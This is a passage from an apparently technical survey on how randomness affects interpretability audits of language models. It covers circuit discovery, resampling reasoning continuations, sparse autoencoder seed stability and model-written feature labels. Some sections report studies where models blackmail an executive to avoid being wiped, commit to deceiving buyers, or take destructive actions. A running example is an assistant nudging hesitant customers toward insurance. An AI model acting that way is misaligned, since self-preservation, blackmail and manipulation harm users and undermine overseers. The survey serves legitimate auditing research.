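Averaging can hide template dependence. Suppose a model uses ten edges for template A and ten other edges for template B. In a dataset with equal numbers of each template, all 20 edges get high average scores, so a 20-edge circuit contains both sets. Another dataset with the same mix gives the same circuit, so the index between the two circuits is 1, even though the index between the circuits for A alone and B alone is 0.

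In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on the box questions. The circuit from the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. A researcher who looked only at the mixed-dataset circuit's faithfulness would have no reason to suspect that it combined two mechanisms.

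They then compared variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences, and counted a circuit as failing on another variant only if it fell short by more than a noise level estimated by bootstrap. Only 43 of the 136 pairs of variants had circuits that each worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, just one of the two circuits did, and in seven pairs neither did. The shortfalls were too large to be explained by sampling noise in the test prompts, which suggests that the models process the variants differently.

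The Jaccard index poorly predicted which circuits would transfer. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one, and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes IOI circuits that form families by template, although the families share some attention heads that serve the same function across them.

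Template dependence is therefore mostly a property of the model. Using more prompts from template A gives a more precise circuit for A but does not make it resemble the circuit for B. Chance still affects the result because the mix of templates varies between random samples. An auditor can remove this variation by fixing the proportions of templates or analyzing each template separately. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their edge scores before looking for circuits, which helps when nobody knows in advance which prompts belong together.

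Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in countless ways. They also report a case in which a circuit chosen to make plural verbs more likely on one prompt made singular verbs more likely on another. If an engineer disabled a circuit that made the budgeting assistant recommend insurance, the assistant might still recommend it to users who phrased their questions differently.

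### What one continuation can show

Language models that reason before answering raise a similar problem, because they might reason differently on another run. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) argues that a single reasoning trace is not enough to explain a model's decision. The paper studies a scenario in which an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail.

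Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four models. They cut each trace before every sentence and had the model write 100 continuations. Some traces contained statements that the model's own survival mattered more than ethics. When the researchers removed these statements and kept regenerating until the idea stayed out of the trace, the rate of blackmail hardly changed. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. An auditor who read only one such trace might still report that self-preservation drove the blackmail. The researchers caution that they examined only text, so the result does not show what happens inside the model.

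One continuation shows that an outcome is possible from a given prefix but gives very little information about how often it occurs. As with repeated audits, the standard error of the estimated rate shrinks with the square root of the number of continuations, *S*. The table gives this error for a true rate of 50%, along with the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence if no continuation shows the outcome.

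| Continuations | Standard error at a true rate of 50% | Upper limit if the behavior never appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 95% |
| 4 | 25 points | 53% |
| 10 | 16 points | 26% |
| 50 | 7 points | 6% |
| 100 | 5 points | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.3% |

Sampling only one continuation per prefix can still be useful across many prefixes. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts a model's solution partway through and regenerates the rest once. The original answer reappears more often when it was correct, so a match suggests, but doesn't prove, that the answer is reliable. In another experiment, on how a model judged résumés, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces per version of a résumé and only one continuation from each sentence. They then averaged over groups of similar sentences, which gave them estimates for kinds of sentences, such as those calling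 a candidate overqualified, but not for any particular sentence.

### How estimates change with more continuations

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested whether real continuations follow the square-root rule. They ran two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions, regenerating from every token for one model and every sentence for the other. As they repeatedly doubled the number of continuations, *S*, the distance between independent estimates fell in proportion to *S* to the power −0.49, almost exactly the rule's −0.5.

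With few continuations per token, the estimated chance of each answer fluctuated from one token to the next. With hundreds, most of the fluctuations disappeared, leaving long smooth stretches and a few sudden changes, called forking points. Someone who used only 20 continuations per token could easily mistake noise for a forking point.

Bigelow and colleagues also pooled data from neighboring positions between forking points. With pooling, 30 continuations per position, taken every four tokens, were about as accurate as 99 without pooling. At the largest forks, the pooled estimates were slightly worse than the raw data. The method's 90% intervals were also too narrow, covering the reference values only 48% to 64% of the time on the questions used to develop it.

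*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports that eight continuations are enough to bring the average error below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than half the error one would expect if every true rate were 50%, possibly because many of the rates were near 0 or 1, where estimates vary less. The comparison also slightly understates the error of small samples, because the researchers drew the eight from the same 64 continuations that served as the reference.

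The number of continuations an auditor needs depends on the claim. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) looked for sentences at which a model commits to deception, in settings such as selling a used car with hidden defects. They generated 50 continuations from each prefix they tested and counted a sentence if it raised the rate of deception by more than 30 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of at most 10 points, so the threshold is three standard errors. Chance would produce a rise that large in about one comparison in 740. They tested 14 or 15 prefixes per trace, which would give a false alarm in roughly 2% of traces. They found such a sentence in 16% to 58% of deceptive traces, depending on the model, so most of these are unlikely to be noise. With four continuations per prefix, the standard error would be 35 points, and a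 30-point rise could easily be chance.

In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) cut math solutions at various points, sampled four continuations from each, and looked for the point where at least three succeeded. Because a prefix with a true success rate of 50% would meet this threshold 31% of the time, Bulut raised the number of continuations to eight in 148 ambiguous cases. About a third of these still had between three and five successes, so not every intermediate success rate was an artifact of small samples.

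Bulut also found that a precise rate can mislead without a baseline. Each continuation had a token limit, and many apparent breakthroughs were just the points where the remaining work fit within it. Bulut compared the continuations with fresh attempts given the same total number of tokens. Only one of 178 problem-model pairs met the criteria for a prefix whose value a fresh attempt could not match, although continuing often saved tokens. Similarly, an auditor who finds that 40% of the budgeting assistant's continuations from a prefix recommend insurance can conclude little without knowing the rate in new conversations.

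### Choosing and replaying prefixes

Prefixes are a sample too. If an auditor tests *m* random prefixes with *S* continuations each, the variance of the average rate is

*σ*²(between)/*m* + *σ*²(within)/(*mS*)

The between-prefix variance comes from real differences in the rate across prefixes, and the within-prefix variance comes from chance in the continuations. Sampling more continuations per prefix reduces only the within-prefix part.

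Suppose the budgeting assistant recommends insurance in 50% of continuations on average, with a standard deviation of 30 points across prefixes. With 20 prefixes and 100 continuations each, the standard error of the estimated average is 6.8 points, and unlimited continuations would reduce it only to 6.7. Spreading the same 2,000 continuations over 2,000 prefixes would reduce the standard error to 1.1 points. Sampling many prefixes is therefore better for estimating how common a behavior is, though many continuations per prefix are useful for explaining a particular transcript.

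The prefixes must also represent the situations that the claim covers. Macar and colleagues started from traces that ended in blackmail, and Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos Preview started from transcripts with destructive actions. Researchers can use such prefixes to study a known problem, but not to measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

The same prefix and seed may not give the same continuation, because researchers usually feed the saved text back into the model, which recomputes its activations with slightly different rounding. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured how this affects estimates of how much a single token changes a model's chance of solving a math problem. The study used tokens where the model had been close to picking a different one, and compared three runs with the same seeds. Two resumed from the model's stored internal state, and one re-fed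 the text.

The two resumed runs differed on 9% to 23% of estimates of whether a token helped, hurt or made no difference. Re-feeding the text raised this by 14 to 28 percentage points. Most of these changes were between zero and a small effect, and they roughly canceled out in averages. They mattered more when Matteson selected the most important tokens. With four continuations per option, the selections from the re-fed and resumed runs had a Jaccard index of 0.68, compared with 0.84 for the two resumed runs. With 16 continuations, the figures were 0.90 and 0.96. When Matteson used software that fixes the order of the additions, all three runs were identical.

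## Random seeds and data order in training sparse autoencoders

Using an SAE introduces randomness into an audit before the auditor chooses any prompts. The SAE's features depend partly on its random initialization, so two SAEs trained on the same activations can give the auditor different features to interpret.

### How SAE training works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into feature strengths:

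*f* = *σ*(*Wx* + *c*)

*W* holds a row of weights for each feature, *c* is a list of constants, and *σ* is a rule that sets most strengths to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the features' directions. Training looks for weights and directions that bring the reconstruction *x̂* close to *x*:

1. A program fills the encoder and decoder with random numbers.
2. It runs the language model on text and stores the activations.
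3. It draws a random batch of stored activations, measures the reconstruction error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.
4. It repeats this with new batches. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used a billion tokens in batches of 8,192, which makes about 122,000 adjustments.

The main types of SAE differ in the rule *σ*. A ReLU SAE sets negative strengths to zero and is trained with a penalty on the sum of the strengths to keep most of them at zero. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero.

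The starting numbers matter because the training objective has many local optima, which are solutions that no small adjustment can improve. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) give this as the mathematical reason SAEs differ, but they found less overlap between the solutions than might be expected.

### Matching features across runs

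The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 14 in one SAE may correspond to feature 9,203 in another. Researchers therefore match features by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The usual threshold for a match is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. This allows matched features to differ considerably, but it is far above the similarity expected by chance. In a space with 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 small's activation vectors, two random directions almost always have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1.

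Suppose SAEs A and B have three features each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

If each feature in A can match its nearest counterpart in B, A1 and A2 both match B1, and two of the three features count as reappearing. One-to-one assignment instead gives every feature its own partner, chosen to maximize the total cosine similarity. It pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, and only A1 passes the threshold. If the researcher lowers the threshold to 0.6, all three pass.

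Paulo and Belrose match features one-to-one using the Hungarian algorithm. They count a feature as shared only if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction give it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues match each feature to the one with the nearest decoder direction in the other SAE. On their data, one-to-one assignment gave almost the same set of matched features, with a Jaccard index of 0.978. The threshold mattered more, and raising it reduced the share of stable features for every type of SAE they tested, although the ranking of the types stayed the same. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) instead allows a feature to correspond to several features in the other SAE, each taking part of its activation.

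Cosine similarity can also mislead when all the directions share an offset. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) grouped activations from the small language model Pythia-160M into clusters and compared the cluster centers. The average cosine between two centers was 0.36, but it fell to about zero after the mean activation was subtracted. SAEs that start from such centers can look similar just because they share this offset.

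### Which source of chance each study varies

The seed controls different things in different studies. Paulo and Belrose gave every SAE the same data in the same order and varied only the starting weights, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In Li (2026), *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, the seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the tokens. In Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, it also changes the data sample. Even so, their ordinary ReLU SAEs learned similar features across seeds, while the SAEs they trained only to preserve the language model's final predictions learned different ones.

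None of these studies varies only the data order of an SAE that starts from random weights. Two experiments come close. In one, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*) started several runs from the same published dictionary and varied both the seed and the data order. The resulting features had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, and 84% had a similarity of at least 0.9. But an already trained dictionary is likely to change less during training than a random one.

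Brzozowski and Chung started both TopK SAEs in each pair from the same decoder directions, taken from cluster centers. They measured the distance between the trained SAEs as 1 minus the average cosine of matched features. For Pythia-160M, the distance was 0.112, compared with 0.200 for SAEs that started from random directions. For an image model, the distances were 0.068 and 0.433. Data order may therefore account for a good part of the disagreement in the language model. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data order, because cluster centers are also a better starting point than random directions, and the encoders' starting weights may have differed.

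Published SAEs can share a seed without an auditor knowing. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. If a feature appears at two neighboring layers in that collection, the shared seed may be part of the reason.

### How many features reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on Pythia-160M and found that they shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, and on average about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. This unmatched fraction fell more slowly with each added seed, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that falls to zero.

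Features without a match in the other SAE can still have good labels. One such feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1, above the average of 0.72. The feature assigned to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and was active on short character sequences inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its high score, and shared features usually had better labels. But the example shows that a single SAE can miss a feature an auditor would find meaningful.

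Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and *k* = 64. They estimated each feature's chance of reappearing as

*p̂* = (number of other SAEs with a match) / 95

The average was about 0.75, but few features were near it. Roughly half were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. Another 8% to 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer.

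The table compares types of SAE on the same layer. JumpReLU is a variant of ReLU that learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
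| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Paulo and Belrose also found that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than ReLU SAEs do. ReLU SAEs reconstruct activations less well for a given number of active features, but that does not fully explain their stability. The second ReLU SAE explains about as much variance as the first TopK SAE and has far fewer unstable features, though it needs almost three times as many active features. But Brzozowski and Chung cite a 2025 study by Song and colleagues that found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ones. Differences in the number of features that never activate may explain part of the conflict.

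### What stable and unstable features do

Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features barely affected the reconstruction or the model's next-token predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more harm.

These results are averages over ordinary web text. A feature that matters only when the budgeting assistant is used by a hesitant customer would hardly affect them, so an auditor cannot dismiss a feature just because it is unstable.

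Among features with good label scores, 39% of the unstable ones had labels that mentioned a "substring", such as "Tor" at the start of words, compared with 11% of the stable ones. Labels for stable features more often described phrases and their function, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the labels, GPT-5 distinguished stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy on a test of 100 features.

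Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the features still got high label scores, but few were stable across seeds. Comparing seeds can therefore expose spurious features that label scores miss.

An unstable feature may be one of several ways to describe the same part of the activation space. Suppose one SAE learns three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space:

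(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1)

Another SAE learns these three:

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3

The two sets of features span the same space, but every cosine between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67 or −0.33, so no feature has a match at the 0.7 threshold.

In an artificial dataset with 100 known features, Gerasimov and colleagues confined 20 features to a shared plane. SAEs consistently recovered the other 80, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2, where the directions that best summarized one SAE's unstable features summarized another's almost as well.

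This would be a case of non-identifiability, since more data would not favor one set of directions over another. Longer training reduced the unstable share in GPT-2, but the share leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their evidence does not prove that every unstable feature arises this way. The shared subspace is also large. By their measure of effective dimension, unstable features occupy about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable features. An auditor who knows only that a concept lies in this subspace therefore knows little about how the model represents it.

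### Why the percentages are not comparable

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compared SAEs trained with different seeds at different widths (numbers of features). The SAEs were trained on embeddings from a Gemini model that turns a whole text into one vector. The table lists these results with others that use a threshold of 0.7, including those from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), which used a tiny SAE to classify reasoning steps.

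| Study | Model | Width | Features with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | ORZ-7B | 15 | 93.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 32,768 | 54.5% |
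| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |

The share seems to fall steadily with width, but *k* and the matching rule also vary. Peng and colleagues used *k* = 32 for the two smaller widths and 64 for the largest, and Paulo and Belrose found that a higher *k* reduces overlap. Paulo and Belrose's matching rule is also stricter because it includes the encoder.

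Increasing an SAE's width does not always reduce its stability across seeds. At one layer of Pythia-160M, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features rose from 42% to 63% as the width went from 16,384 to 65,536. At another layer, the share of unstable features rose from 10% to 47% when the width doubled from 32,768 to 65,536. An auditor therefore cannot estimate one SAE's stability from a figure published for another. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error when evaluating an SAE.

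Larger SAEs can also have more reproducible features even when the percentage is lower. In Peng and colleagues' results, 91.8% of features were reproducible in SAEs with 512 features (about 470), compared with 54.5% in SAEs with 32,768 (about 17,900). They argue that models have a fixed set of basic features and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. As evidence, about 70% of the directions in their 4,096-feature SAEs had matches in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their directions.

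Paulo and Belrose doubt that such a set exists, and regard an SAE as one useful way to divide up the activation space. Under both views, common features should reappear more often than rare ones, but the views differ on whether a large enough SAE would recover the remaining features consistently too. Peng and colleagues have tested their theory only on embedding models, and name testing it on the internal layers of language models as a next step.

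### Remedies for seed dependence

One remedy is to pool features from several SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues merged near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features most likely to reappear, and used them to initialize a new SAE, which they trained briefly. The new SAE had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary TopK SAE and explained almost as much variance. Its average label score rose from 0.818 to 0.850 and two other benchmark scores fell slightly, but changes this small could be noise. During the extra training, some features drifted toward less reproducible directions, which suggests that these directions help with reconstruction.

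Pooling several SAEs multiplies the compute needed for training and discards features that only one SAE found. Discarding them suits a researcher who wants a dependable dictionary, but an auditor looking for a rare hidden objective may prefer to keep and examine them.

In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs, which restrict each direction to a weighted average of reference points taken from the data, and reported that these SAEs produced more stable dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung found that each run had started from the same cluster centers, so the distance between the dictionaries was zero before training began. When they gave the runs different starting directions, the distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts reached 0.17.

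They also removed the archetypal restriction but kept the shared start. The distance for Pythia-160M fell from 0.170 to 0.112, so the restriction had made the runs less alike. They distinguish stability, where two finished SAEs agree, from stabilization, where SAEs with different starts converge. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the features, because a shared start, like a fixed seed, only hides the variation. They tested one layer of one language model and one class of images, and did not search over settings, so the restriction might still help elsewhere.

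Other remedies involve trade-offs. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) trains an SAE to learn features in order of importance. On Gemma 2 2B, the most important features were more stable than in a related design, but average stability was lower. Gerasimov and colleagues gave more weight to directions in which activations vary little, which reduced instability but made reconstruction substantially worse.

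### Whether the same intervention has the same effect

Matching directions does not show that two features do the same thing, because they may be active on different tokens. Li tested this in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature's contribution at one layer, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the change in the output. Li then did the same with the matching feature from another seed's SAE and computed

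*ε* = (squared distance between the two changes) / (squared size of the first change)

A pair passed if *ε* was at most 0.25. A second change in the same direction but half as large would just pass.

Of the 2,560 pairs in each of three settings, 12% passed at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with half as many features. A stricter or looser limit changed these percentages but not their order. When Li shuffled the matches, no pair passed, so the original passes were not due to chance. Li calculated uncertainty intervals by resampling the features but not the SAEs, and an interval for new seeds would require resampling both.

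The usual 0.7 threshold was a poor guide to these results. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7 failed. The geometry explains why. At the layer where the researcher removes the features, the error is

1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*

where *c* is the cosine of the two directions, *ρ* measures how well their activations agree across tokens, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the activations are identical, *ρ* and *r* are both 1, and a cosine of 0.7 gives an error of 0.6. This is more than twice the limit. The rule that best predicted success from the cosines alone required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96.

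Li also tried to reproduce each removal with a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE, but this helped little. Among pairs with weak matches, at most 11 passed in any setting. An intervention may therefore not carry over even when two SAEs share a subspace, because they may activate their features on different tokens. Li tested only image models, so the rates may differ for language models.

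Broader conclusions can hold even when the features change. *SALVE* (2025) trained ten autoencoders on a classifier's activations, varying the starting weights and the data order. The autoencoders learned different features, but suppressing a given class reduced accuracy by nearly the same amount with each one, and the same classes were the hardest to suppress.

### Two claims an audit might make

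Suppose the auditor of the budgeting assistant finds the hesitation feature in one SAE and reports that the model has a feature for overcoming a customer's hesitation. To support that claim, the auditor could train SAEs with other seeds, look for the feature in each, and check whether removing it has the same effect.

If the direction appears in only one SAE, it may still be useful evidence. The auditor can read the passages where it is active and test whether removing it stops the assistant from recommending insurance. These tests concern the assistant itself, so a positive result counts whichever seed produced the direction. But the auditor should make a narrower claim, for example that removing this direction reduced insurance recommendations by a stated amount. That result would not show that the assistant has a separate component for hesitation, or that no other direction is involved.

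Failing to find a feature for hesitation is weaker evidence, especially from a single SAE. If a feature appears in a share *p* of SAEs, the chance that *n* independently seeded SAEs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.3, one SAE misses the feature 70% of the time, and nine all miss it 4% of the time. For *p* = 0.05, nine all miss it 63% of the time. The auditor cannot estimate *p* for a feature that has never appeared.

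Training SAEs with more seeds does not help if the dictionaries are too small for rare features, if the training text contains no hesitant customers, or if the feature is present under a misleading label. The auditor can test the search by checking whether the same SAEs have features for harmless topics that are about as rare in the training text as hesitant customers and that the assistant clearly handles well. If those features are also missing, the lack of a hesitation feature is weak evidence about the assistant.

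## Labels written by language models and the selection of top features

Auditors use language models to label an SAE's features and to score the labels. When researchers repeat this with different example passages, the labels tend to stay similar, but the scores of individual features can change a great deal, and so can any shortlist based on them.

### How models write and score labels

For the hesitation feature in the budgeting assistant, chance can enter at each step:

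1. A program samples a large body of text, runs the assistant and the SAE on it, and records where the feature is active. The choice of text is a random draw.
2. The program picks passages to show the labeling model. It can take the ones with the strongest activations, which involves no further chance, or draw them at random. It can also draw the same number from each tenth of the activation range.
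3. The labeling model reads the passages and writes a label, such as "overcoming a customer's hesitation". It samples its words, so a second attempt might give "persuading reluctant buyers".
4. The program draws passages for scoring, some that activate the feature and some that don't.
5. A scoring model reads the label and makes predictions about these passages, and the program compares the predictions with the real activations. The scoring model may sample its answers too.

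Simulation is one of several ways researchers score labels. The scoring model predicts how strongly the feature is active, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths, so 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would give.

For detection, the scoring model predicts whether each passage activates the feature. The score is the probability that it rates a random activating passage above a random non-activating one, with ties counting as half. If the model's output is only yes or no, the score is the average of its success rates on activating and non-activating passages. A model that correctly classifies eight of ten activating passages and nine of ten non-activating ones scores (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

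Fuzzing is similar but tests the label against individual tokens. The program marks tokens in each passage, sometimes the wrong ones, and the scoring model decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) introduced a score called purity, which measures whether a feature's strongest activations all involve the labeled concept. A language model rates each passage 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. FADE drops the passages rated 1 and ranks the rest from strongest to weakest activation. For each passage that contains the concept, it then computes the share of passages up to and including that one that contain it. Purity is the average of these shares. If the first and third of four ranked passages contain the concept, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so purity is 0.83.

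These scores can disagree about the same label. Paulo and colleagues point out that a label can score well on fuzzing if it identifies the right tokens, even if it misses the contexts in which the feature is active. Puri and colleagues found that many labels for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had high simulation scores but low purity. The top tenth of features by simulation score had lower purity than the sample as a whole.

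Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels against passages of text. These ratings agreed moderately with the scores, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

A score is noisier when it is based on fewer passages. If the scoring model classifies each passage correctly 80% of the time, the detection score has a standard error of 0.09 with ten passages of each kind and 0.03 with 100 of each. Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each when they compared labeling methods.

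### How much scores change between runs

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how consistently these four scores rank features. They used an SAE with 16,384 features for Pythia-160M and trained another with 65,536 features for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. In each experiment they aimed for about 250 active features and changed one part of the process:

- For the corpus, they used four text collections: the Pile (a mixed collection on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and computer code.
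- For the draw, they made five random selections of ten passages from the 100 that activated each feature most strongly.
- For the labeling model, they compared Gemini Flash with GPT-4o mini.
- For the wording, they scored each label and three paraphrases of it on the same passages.

The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) for each experiment, with Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second. An ICC near 1 means the scores mostly reflect lasting differences between features.

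| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Labeling model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores are reliable when only the wording changes. This is partly because Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, but the ICCs on Pythia-160M were still 0.80 and 0.87 when GPT-4o mini wrote them. All four scores are unreliable when the passages change, and the ICC is about zero for simulation and purity.

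Low reliability across corpora is not necessarily a fault. One feature in Pythia-160M had the label "specific bacterial species" on the Pile and a label about computer viruses on code, and both may be right because the feature may respond to infection in general. But van der Ben and colleagues report poor agreement even between C4 and the Pile, which are both general collections. By contrast, the program draws each set of ten passages from the same 100, so a feature's score should not depend much on which ten it picks.

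Fuzzing is unreliable in every experiment, although it agreed best with people in the study by Paulo and colleagues. Its unreliability here may be because its average scores were only 0.51 to 0.57, barely above guessing, and the ICC is low whenever most labels score about the same.

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared these sources of variation with the effect of changing the SAE type. Draws accounted for about half the variation in simulation scores and over 60% of the variation in purity. The SAE type accounted for 3% or less in every case except detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 15%. These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives somewhat different ones, but in both, the four pipeline choices together account for more variation than the SAE type.

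They used Gemini Flash as the scoring model throughout, so their results do not show how much a different scoring model would change them. Puri and colleagues give some idea of this by comparing several models' ratings with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating for 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated 0, 79% of those it rated 2, and only 45% of those it rated 1. These disagreements affect purity because the program drops passages rated 1, so two scoring models can produce different sets of passages to rank.

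### When the label stays the same but the score changes

Changes in the labels do not fully explain changes in the scores. Van der Ben and colleagues converted the labels to vectors and compared them. The average cosine similarity between labels from different draws was 0.89 on Pythia-160M, higher than between labels from different labeling models (0.85). Yet the scores were far less reliable across draws than across labeling models. An auditor therefore cannot check the scores by confirming that the labels look alike.

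Feature 2208 in Pythia-160M is the clearest example. Its label was nearly the same in all five draws and described algebraic equations and variables. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The table compares these scores with the average for all features in the experiment.

| Draw | Feature 2208 | Average, Pythia-160M | Average, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
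| 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 4 | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 5 | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

In four of the five draws, feature 2208 scored within 0.1 of the average, so most of its instability came from something that affected all the features at once. Van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as stable in most of their experiments, but the average simulation and purity scores were unstable across draws.

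If each feature had its own independent draw, the averages would vary little from draw to draw. The simulation scores of the 239 Pythia features had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.35 within each draw, so their average should have a standard error of only about 0.02. The averages for the two models also rise and fall together. The most likely explanation is that the features shared a seed, which might, for example, have picked the same positions from every feature's ranked list of 100 passages.

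These shared shifts also help explain the negative ICCs. The version of the ICC that Van der Ben and colleagues used for draws counts a shift in every feature's score as disagreement, even if the ranking stays the same, and this can make the estimate negative. A negative value therefore doesn't necessarily mean that rankings are less consistent than chance, which is how they interpret it for simulation. On Pythia-160M, the 95% intervals for simulation and purity include zero, so those two values are consistent with no reliability. On Apertus-8B, both intervals lie below zero.

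The scores are still unreliable without the shifts. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing the shifts raises the simulation ICC to only about 0.12 on Pythia-160M and 0.04 on Apertus-8B. Most of the remaining variation is noise in individual features.

Small samples may be one source of this noise. The paper describes simulation as predicting activations token by token, but with the published prompt, the scoring model gives one number per passage. If it rated only ten passages, the measured correlation for a feature with a true correlation of zero would have a standard error of about 0.3, as large as the spread the researchers observed.

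### Stable averages of unstable scores

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) seems at first to reach the opposite conclusion. Chanin examined SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for comparing SAEs. Its autointerpretability test picks 1,000 features at random, has one model label them, and has another predict which passages activate them, much as in detection. Chanin ran the test five times on an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with a new seed each time. The average score was 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.5%. With the same 1,000 features in every run, the CV was 0.2%. On three other SAEs, the CV was 0.4% or less.

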